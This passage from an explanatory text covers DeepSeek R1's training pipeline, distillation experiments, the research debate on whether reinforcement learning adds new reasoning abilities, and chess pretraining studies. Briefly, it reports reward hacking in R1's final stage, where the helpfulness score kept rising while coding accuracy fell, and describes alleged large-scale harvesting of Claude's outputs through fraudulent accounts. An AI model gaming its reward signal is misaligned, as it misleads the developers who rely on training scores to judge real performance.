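| Codeforces rating (contest programming) | 1134 | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
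| Aider-Polyglot (practical programming) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (format instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (AI judge) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (AI judge) | 85.5 | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

**Cold-start SFT.** The researchers had R1-Zero generate several solutions to each of a few thousand problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to reason in the first person because users find this more engaging, but acknowledges in the supplement that it may lead them to trust the model more than they should.

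Guo and colleagues made Dev1 by fine-tuning V3-Base on a few thousand examples derived from R1-Zero's output. This raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, roughly two thirds of the gain that R1-Zero made from the same base model in 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. They describe Dev1's score as a partial loss compared with R1-Zero and blame the small dataset, but Dev1 was not trained from R1-Zero.

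The second stage, reasoning RL, repeated the R1-Zero method starting from Dev1, with an extra reward for the proportion of words in the right language. AIME accuracy rose by 15 points and both contest programming scores improved. Scores on the two benchmarks with AI judges changed only slightly, one up and one down. In a separate test on a 7B model, the language reward kept the language of the text consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores.

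For the second round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the researchers had Dev2 generate solutions to a large set of problems and kept the correct ones, about 600,000. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and software work. They then fine-tuned V3-Base again on the combined set, starting from its original weights. The largest gain was on Aider-Polyglot, which the researchers attributed to the added software data.

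Dev3 is the most informative checkpoint for locating the source of the gain. It had no reinforcement learning of its own, only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on selected text, yet it scored 78.1% on AIME, about the same as R1-Zero and slightly above Dev2, which generated the solutions. Selection can explain why Dev3 outscored Dev2, since Dev3 was trained on Dev2's successes without its failures. Llama 3's six rounds also restarted SFT from the pretrained model and carried progress forward through the data.

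The final RL stage ran for 1,700 steps. It used rule-based rewards for reasoning, and in the last 400 steps the researchers added general instructions, which reward models scored for helpfulness and safety. They stopped there because longer training against the helpfulness model led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while accuracy on Codeforces problems fell. InstructGPT's predecessors had shown the same pattern when trained to write summaries.

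Scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard rose by about 25 and 17 points in this stage. Both benchmarks use a language model as judge, and DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on pairs that V3 had judged using Arena-Hard's prompt format. The training therefore rewarded something close to what Arena-Hard measures, and the gain on that benchmark in particular may overstate the improvement users would notice. However, R1 also shared first place in a January 2025 Chatbot Arena ranking, which is based on people's votes between anonymous models and adjusts for length and formatting. Guo and colleagues call the stage's gains in code and mathematics marginal. That fits the AIME result, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in either of the two previous stages.

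The finished R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics contest (78.8% against 88.1%), so making the reasoning readable may have reduced performance. R1 was also worse than V3 at following format instructions. Its clearest advantages over V3 are in mathematics and contest programming, where a program could check the answer. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000 in rented GPU time, excluding pretraining.

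At its release, R1 was about equal to OpenAI's o1 on AIME 2024, scoring 79.8% against 79.2%. It is far behind the leading models of late 2026. R1 couldn't use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, R1 solved 49.2% and V3 solved 42.0%, a much smaller gain than in mathematics. Production training runs in 2026, such as Microsoft AI's, include long software-engineering tasks.

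### Reinforcement learning against distillation on the same small model

Dev3 showed that V3-Base could learn R1's reasoning from text. DeepSeek next tested whether other models could do the same, and whether they could have reached the same level without learning from R1. It trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science questions, much as R1-Zero had. The other had only SFT on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage.

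| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher than the model trained with reinforcement learning on every benchmark. On AIME, a single attempt by the distilled model was more accurate than the most common of 64 answers from the reinforcement-learning model. The latter was still about as good as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size, so the reinforcement learning had not simply failed.

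The experiment doesn't isolate the reason, but the two methods differ in ways that favour distillation here. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the student writes, so the student learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt. Distillation can show it a complete correct solution from a far larger model. Distillation also provides a much denser training signal. GRPO gives one number for a whole attempt of up to 32,768 tokens, whereas SFT gives a target for every token, and the 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. The distilled model also benefited from all the computation that had gone into its teacher, so the result doesn't mean that distillation takes less compute overall, although it does when a suitable teacher already exists.

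Results from even smaller models fit this explanation. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers became repetitive as they grew longer, and the extra text did not help. Lambert reports a similar threshold across the field in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, another chapter of his textbook, where he says several sources suggest that this kind of training became workable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards.

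DeepSeek also fine-tuned five other models on the same 800,000 examples. Together with Dev3 they form an experiment in the opposite direction, with the post-training data fixed and the starting weights varied:

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
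| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (Dev3) | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 |

Identical examples led to anything from 28.9% to 78.1% on AIME. Size explains much of the spread but not all of it, because the 70B Llama model scored below the 32B Qwen model on AIME, and the 8B Llama below the 7B Qwen, which came from a series specialised in mathematics. (The comparison is not perfectly clean. Learning rates differed, and the 70B Llama had already had post-training.)

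The smallest model also shows that a transferred gain can be narrow. With 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 28.9% on AIME, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. But it scored lower than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond (33.8% against 49.9%) and LiveCodeBench (16.9% against 32.9%). The examples taught it to work through competition mathematics but did not give it the knowledge the other tests require.

Much of R1's gain can be transferred to a model with a different architecture by training it on generated text, without GRPO or DeepSeek's weights. Producing that text took a strong base model and a long reinforcement learning run, and how much a student model gains from it depends on the student's own pretraining. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on the distilled models, although the researchers expected it to improve them substantially.

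### Training on a rival's outputs

If reasoning can be transferred as text, a developer that sells access to a model is also selling training material to its competitors. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using answers from its model Claude on a large scale to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on network addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies.

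Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that developers routinely apply it to their own models. It objects that these companies broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. Some of the prompts it attributes to DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce material for SFT. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that it worked as a reward model. Anthropic also believes that such campaigns generate tasks for reinforcement learning. A rival's API can therefore supply the tasks, scores and examples, which make up most of a post-training pipeline.

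In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter. Alibaba had not responded when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder".

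In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, applied the accusation to R1 itself. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that DeepSeek has run organised distillation campaigns since at least 2024 to train both R1 and V3. It names five other companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. A spokesperson said developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique, and that calling it an attack is a double standard.

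The two sides agree that distillation is common but disagree about whether this use of it was illegitimate. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. In R1's own experiments, 800,000 good examples took a 32B model to 72.6% on AIME, so millions of exchanges could matter a lot if a large share of them became training data. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are far fewer, and Anthropic does not link them to R1.

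Blocking suspicious accounts may not prevent distillation either. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers direct extraction fairly simple to stop, but sees no easy way to stop developers from buying conversations that third parties have had with a model.

### What the base model had already read

The main doubt about R1-Zero as a demonstration of what reinforcement learning can do is that V3-Base may have already learned to reason from its pretraining data, even without any deliberate copying. In the supplement, DeepSeek says that it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But it acknowledges that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the large amount of mathematics and code exposed the base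 model to a significant volume of written-out reasoning.

Outsiders can't examine this directly because DeepSeek released the weights but not the training data. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that peer review led the team to say more about the kinds of data it used. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critic of the Nature paper still finds the disclosure opaque and the work hard to reproduce. But others have repeated the general method in the open. Lambert lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, from March 2025, as a full replication of reinforcement learning on a base model with public weights and data.

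The simplest concern is that V3-Base had seen the test questions. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten words or word pieces with an evaluation question or its solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. The researchers acknowledge that this filter misses paraphrases. AIME 2025 is a better check because the exam did not exist during training. R1 solved 75% of its problems, close to its 79.8% on the 2024 exam, while V3 solved 22%. The 2025 test had only 15 problems, so each counts for almost seven percentage points, but memorised answers can't explain such a large gap between R1 and V3.

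It is harder to test whether the base model had learned a style of reasoning from other AI systems. To address this, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B. That model was released in August 2024, a month before o1, the first reasoning model, so its pretraining data could not have included o1's output. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 and 18.1% of AIME 2025. The version that Alibaba had given conventional post-training solved 7.9% and 4.6%.

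This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without examples from an earlier reasoning model. It is weaker evidence about how much of V3-Base's rise to 77.9% depended on its pretraining text. Qwen2-Math specializes in mathematics, so its training data presumably included many worked solutions written by people. The same approach gave no meaningful gain on the earlier 7B model, which also suggests that the pretraining text matters a great deal at a given size. DeepSeek's researchers similarly think that pretraining enabled V3-Base to produce plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning then selected and strengthened the good ones.

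## Does reinforcement learning add abilities the base model lacks?

DeepSeek's researchers think reinforcement learning mainly strengthens solutions that the base model can already produce. If so, a trained model may solve problems far more often without solving any that its base model could not. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and concluded that the methods of the time added no fundamentally new reasoning. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

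### Few attempts against many

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR, giving both the same problems and up to 1,024 attempts at each. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, along with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They tested these pairs on six benchmarks, from GSM8K's school problems to AIME 2024. They also tested other pairs on programming and questions about images, but the starting models in those pairs had already had some fine-tuning. None of the prompts included worked examples.

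With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher. But pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, rose faster for the base models, which generally overtook the trained models after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the DAPO model led its base by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but lost the lead as k grew. A 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

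The researchers also ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, and tested each checkpoint on 821 new problems from the same collection:

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
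| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain on new problems and reduced coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, and coverage of the new ones fell by more than 4 points. This looks a lot like overfitting to a small training set, so some of the narrowing may come from training too long on too few problems.

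The paper's claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large k is also too strong for its data. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms scored between 96.4% and 97.4% at k = 256, slightly above the base model's 96.2%. The choice of algorithm mattered little. On the 821 new problems, the six trained models scored between 23.8% and 28.1% with one attempt, far below the base model's score with 256 attempts.

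### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Take ten problems. The base model solves five of them in 40% of attempts and the other five in 4%. After training, the rates are 90% and 0.5%. Averaging pass@k over the ten problems gives:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 45% |
| 4 | 51% | 51% |
| 10 | 66% | 52% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

Accuracy has doubled, but pass@100 has dropped by 29 points. With 1,000 attempts, the trained model would still solve each of the harder problems with a probability of about 99%, so "narrower coverage" always refers to a particular number of attempts.

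Training can make a model worse at harder problems because easier problems dominate the updates and change weights that the model also uses for the harder ones. With eight rollouts per task, a problem with a 40% solve rate produces a mix of correct and incorrect answers 98% of the time, so it almost always contributes to the update. A problem with a 4% solve rate does so only 28% of the time. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) models this mathematically by splitting each answer into a choice of strategy and its execution. In its model, training strengthens the strategies that work on the training problems, and this preference carries over to similar-looking problems. If a similar-looking problem needs a different strategy, the language model becomes less likely to try it.

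Less varied answers explain only part of the trained model's drop in pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues raised the model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k.

### The case for elicitation

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an Interconnects essay by Lambert, compares the base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis and engine, and post-training to the work on aerodynamics and other systems that makes the car much faster during the season. His best argument is that reinforcement learning needs little data. One earlier project fine-tuned a model on up to 14.3 million mathematics examples, whereas reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts can take a model much further. It is much easier to see how so few problems could bring out mathematics the model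 had already learned than how they could teach it that much. Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills and not only change style, but he thinks eliciting behaviour is usually far more efficient than teaching it.

If reinforcement learning mostly picks out good answers that the base model can already write, a better way of sampling from the base model should produce similar results. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* without changing any weights. They aimed to sample whole answers with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the answer and α is 4. This makes likely answers much more likely and the others less likely.

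Lowering the temperature does something similar one token at a time, but it favours a first token with many mediocre continuations over one with a single good continuation. Suppose a model can write only three answers. One starts with token A and has probability 0.4, and the other two start with token B and have probability 0.3 each. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power gives A a 61% chance, because the most likely answer starts with it. Low temperature instead applies that power to the first token's probabilities (0.4 for A and 0.6 for B), which gives B an 84% chance.

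Nobody can list all possible answers, so the sampler approximates p^α. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after that point. It then chooses between the old and new versions, favouring the one with the higher probability under the base model, without ever checking whether an answer is correct. After ten rewrites, it moves on to the next block.

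| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, new sampler | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO on MATH problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

GRPO gained 29 points on MATH500. Lowering the temperature gained 19 points without extra compute, and the new sampler gained 25. The sampler also kept the base model's coverage at large k. So for this model, most of the benefit of reinforcement learning was available from the original weights. However, the sampler generates nearly nine times as many tokens to produce each answer. Its answers also averaged under 700 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about the very long reasoning of a model like R1-Zero. The sampler's largest advantage over GRPO was on HumanEval, where Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft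 model, scored 73.2% with the sampler and 13.4% after GRPO. Part of that gap arose because the GRPO run had made the model worse than its starting score of 21.3%.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual tokens instead. It compared the base and trained models' most likely tokens at each position in the base models' answers to MATH problems. They differed at only about 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model's prediction was uncertain, and the trained model's token was nearly always among the base model's top five. Substituting the trained model's tokens at those positions raised accuracy to exactly the trained model's level. That match was inevitable because both models always took their most likely token, so replacing the base model's token wherever the two differ reproduces the trained model's answer.

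Akgül and colleagues' training method, ReasonMaxxer, is better evidence. It collects a few hundred attempts by the base model at tens of problems, marks which are correct, and adjusts the model only at the token positions where it is uncertain. They report that it matches or beats full reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks at about a thousandth of the training cost.

Every token in an answer can be among the base model's five most likely choices even though the whole answer is extremely unlikely. Suppose a solution passes through 20 uncertain points and the base model chooses correctly 30% of the time at each. It will write the complete solution about once in 29 billion attempts, while a model that chooses correctly 97% of the time will write it in 54% of attempts. The base model could have produced every token, but in practice nobody would have seen it solve the problem. Whether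 the improvement counts as selection or as a new ability depends partly on how those terms are defined.

Counting whole solutions gives more direct evidence. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5B model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its single attempts were correct. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation behaved differently from reinforcement learning. A 7B Qwen model trained on R1's outputs solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts (k) they tested, as one would expect if those outputs contained reasoning the base model could not produce.

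### Longer and more varied training

Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would change the result. NVIDIA's 2025 ProRL project trained a small reasoning model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares that model with its starting point on puzzles such as graph colouring, where linked nodes in a network must have different colours.

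On the standard version, ProRL raised pass@1 from 14% to 100%. The starting model also reached 100% given 64 attempts, so this gain was in reliability. On a harder version, pass@1 rose from 12% to 96%, and the starting model needed 2,048 attempts to reach 100%. On graphs with 20 nodes, the starting model scored 0.0% with either one or two attempts, while the ProRL model scored 88.1% with one and 98.0% with two.

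The starting model solved 10% of the 15-node graphs but none of the 20-node ones. A constant error rate per node would predict about 5% on the larger graphs, which suggests that accumulated errors don't fully explain the failure. The model may have lacked a method for solving them, or it may have run out of space for the answer. *The Invisible Leash* also reports that ProRL's coverage shrank on some tasks.

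NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a follow-up project that ran for more than 3,000 steps over five domains, and reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@k. The project's engineers periodically reset the reference model for the KL penalty, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sets of results by proposing that early training concentrates on solutions that already work, which narrows coverage, and that prolonged training then widens coverage through exploration. This fits ProRL's results, but in the run by Yue and colleagues, coverage of new problems fell faster late in training than early on. Longer training alone is apparently not enough to widen coverage. ProRL also used more varied tasks, so its results don't show how much the longer training contributed.

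### Lucky guesses

Another objection is that base models may succeed at large k by guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. With 1,024 blind guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 64%. A model that has worked out roughly what the answer looks like will do better, still without solving the problem.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. They compared the DAPO model with its base, Qwen2.5-32B. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts.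 The gap was especially large on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

Rewarding only the final answer can also improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time while faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. In a large GRPO group, attempts with correct reasoning get an average advantage of about +1.5, and those with faulty reasoning get about −0.4, so the update favours correct reasoning on average. Attempts that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning still get rewarded, and after 180 training steps, many of the right answers to easy training problems still rested on flawed reasoning.

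A weakness of the study is that an 8B language model judged the reasoning. The researchers ran the model several times on each attempt and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but it was distilled from R1 and could well score reasoning written in a similar style more highly.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the models' reasoning on problems they rarely solved. On GSM8K, the 7B base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small and come from a smaller model, so they don't refute Wen and colleagues, but they show that some of the base model's late successes aren't luck. Programming is a better check because a wrong program seldom passes a full set of tests by accident, and Yue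 and colleagues saw the base models catch up there too. Wen and colleagues cite an exception, AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers reported a lasting advantage over the base model on LiveCodeBench.

### Partial credit

Ordinary RLVR has nothing to reinforce on problems that the model never solves, and Cai and colleagues point out that these are the problems that would extend its abilities. They propose a curriculum of gradually harder tasks. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested a different remedy, a reward for partial progress.

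Researchers chose one problem from AIME 2025, which asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation, and made three versions of a 7B Qwen model. They left one version unchanged, trained one towards the correct answer and trained one away from it. Each version then went through reinforcement learning on that problem. The experiment used two kinds of reward. The sparse reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. The dense reward also gave partial credit for each of five intermediate steps, which a 32B language model checked for.

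| Starting model | Before | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that the limit Yue and colleagues found comes from sparse rewards, and that a dense, accurate reward can teach behaviour the base model has almost no chance of producing. The second row shows how much the reward matters, but it doesn't show a gain beyond pass@k. A model that succeeds in 3.9% of attempts already has about a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. Training made that model succeed reliably, but it didn't raise the success rate of the model that started at zero.

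That last model did make progress, with its average reward rising to about 0.6. An answer earns that much if it completes all five steps but gets the final number wrong, or if it gives 118 when the correct answer is 117. The model may have relearned most of the solution while the earlier training still kept it from the answer. In any case, the researchers trained and tested on the same single problem and wrote its intermediate steps into the reward, so a model could reach 92% by learning this solution without getting better at similar problems. Developers also can't write this kind of reward for a problem that nobody has solved, because they don't know its steps.

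The pattern was similar on a simpler task, in which the researchers rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation. A 1.7B model that initially produced it 0.5% of the time reached 10% with the sparse reward and 49% when near matches earned partial credit. An 8B model that never produced it in 10,000 samples stayed at zero with either reward.

Clay and colleagues also report good evidence for elicitation. They trained a 7B Qwen mathematics model on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards, and its scores in the subject rose, confirming an earlier finding. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from what the model already knew. They attribute it to common answers being sampled most and therefore rewarded most, but this seems incomplete, since random rewards would penalise those answers just as often. The same training cut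 the GSM8K score of OLMo 3, a fully open model, from 86% to about 32%. Much of the evidence on both sides of this debate comes from Qwen models, so it may not apply to other families.

### What pass@k can settle

If a base model solves a problem in a reasonable number of attempts, with sound reasoning, then reinforcement learning did not need to add the ability to solve it. Showing that a base model lacks an ability is harder, because even 1,024 failures in a row are compatible with a true solve rate of about 0.3%. Training that raises a solve rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100 raises pass@1024, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, from about 10% to almost 100%, even though the base model could already solve the problem occasionally.

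Cheng and colleagues trained a 14B Qwen base model on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model could rarely solve. Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. On mathematics, training usually raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024. They prove that, in their model of strategy choice, shifting probability among existing strategies can either raise or lower pass@1024.

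They also used a language model to sort solutions by approach. The trained model used an average of 2.7 approaches per question, compared with 3.2 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of its answers used an approach that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming task, all 16 base attempts compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's attempts used binary search. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that an approach is new, because an approach the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time.

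Stronger evidence for new abilities comes from small artificial tasks, where researchers can inspect every step. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that a pretrained model had no practical chance of solving the hardest held-out problems, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved them reliably within 16 attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers improved it faster at first, but the gains then levelled off.

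*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to solve chains of three to five linked sub-problems when the earlier fine-tuning data had included chains of two. When the data had included only single sub-problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can teach such combinations from scratch, so the result probably depends on the task. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that whether reinforcement learning adds abilities also depends on what the base model can already do.

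No choice of k solves this problem. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so that share is close to 100% for problems whose solutions are short enough to write. For this reason, *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, but such small values can miss rare solutions. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes reporting the share of problems a model solves at or above a chosen rate. In the ten-problem example, the base model solves all ten at least 3% of the time and none at least 80% of the time, while the trained model solves five at either threshold. Training therefore loses five problems at the lower threshold and gains five at the higher one, which a single pass@k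 score would hide.

### Why reliability matters

People who ask a model a question usually get one answer and may not be able to tell whether it is right. For them, raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 90% makes a useless model useful, even if the base model could have found the answer after enough attempts. Where a test can identify the correct answer, the same improvement reduces the average number of attempts needed from 20 to about 1.1.

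Reliability matters even more for long tasks. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time completes the task in 36% of attempts, and raising the per-step rate to 99% increases this to 82%. The agent often can't try a step many times and keep the best outcome, because it acts on each result before it takes the next step.

Training that only makes existing skills more reliable can also let a later round of training teach tasks that were previously out of reach. Suppose a task requires three skills, and the model succeeds at each 10% of the time. It completes the task once in 1,000 attempts, and a group of eight rollouts contains a success less than 1% of the time, so reinforcement learning rarely has a success to reinforce. If earlier training has raised each skill to 90%, the model completes the task 73% of the time, and 92% of groups contain both successes and failures. Chess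 experiments that control the pretraining data test this kind of dependence on earlier training more directly, and Cursor's best-of-k curves for its Composer 2 model provide relevant evidence from a commercial system.

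## Experiments that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together

Outsiders rarely know what data a released model such as Qwen was pretrained on, so it is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning taught it something new or brought out what it had already learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by training models from scratch on different amounts of text and then putting each through the same later stages. This would be far too expensive with models of commercial size, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did it with chess, where small models already play reasonably well and a program can check every move.

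### A full training pipeline for chess

The chess models are ordinary language models with a vocabulary of 81 tokens. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination square, and a flag for special cases such as check or castling. The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5M to 1B parameters, to predict the next token in games that people played on the website Lichess in 2022. The full collection of games has 54 billion tokens, and the researchers trained the models on varying amounts of it.

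The next stage, SFT, taught the models to reason before moving. Game records contain no reasoning, so the researchers generated it with a pretrained model. They sampled several continuations of each puzzle position, merged those that began with the same moves into a tree, and wrote out the tree branch by branch, followed by the correct solution. The reasoning therefore consists entirely of chess moves. SFT on the solutions alone also raised pass@1 at every model size, but adding the reasoning gave larger models a higher pass@16, especially on harder puzzles.

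The researchers ran reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The test set held 1,480 other puzzles at five difficulty levels. To keep models from recalling the answers, the researchers deleted every pretraining game that passed through a position in the puzzle sets.

Pretraining makes a large difference even before reinforcement learning. *Chess SFT Models*, the page for the released checkpoints, lists two scores for each, which appear to be pass@1 and pass@16. These are the results for the 680M model after SFT:

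| Pretraining tokens | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 billion | 0.8% | 7.1% |
| 0.64 billion | 18.1% | 55.2% |
| 6.4 billion | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| 48 billion | 43.4% | 81.4% |

The model with the least pretraining would be a poor candidate for GRPO. It fails about 93% of the puzzles even with 16 attempts at each, so most groups of 16 rollouts on puzzles like these would contain no correct solution to reinforce.

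### Pretraining loss and the score after reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p is always 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if p is always 25%, it is 1.39. Perplexity is e^loss, which is 2 and 4 in these examples.

Shen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning from 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining. On puzzles of medium difficulty, pass@1 rose roughly in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute. Each run therefore needs only two numbers to describe it: its score at some fixed amount of compute, and its slope, the number of points it gains each time compute grows tenfold. The researchers found that they could predict both from pretraining:

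score = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

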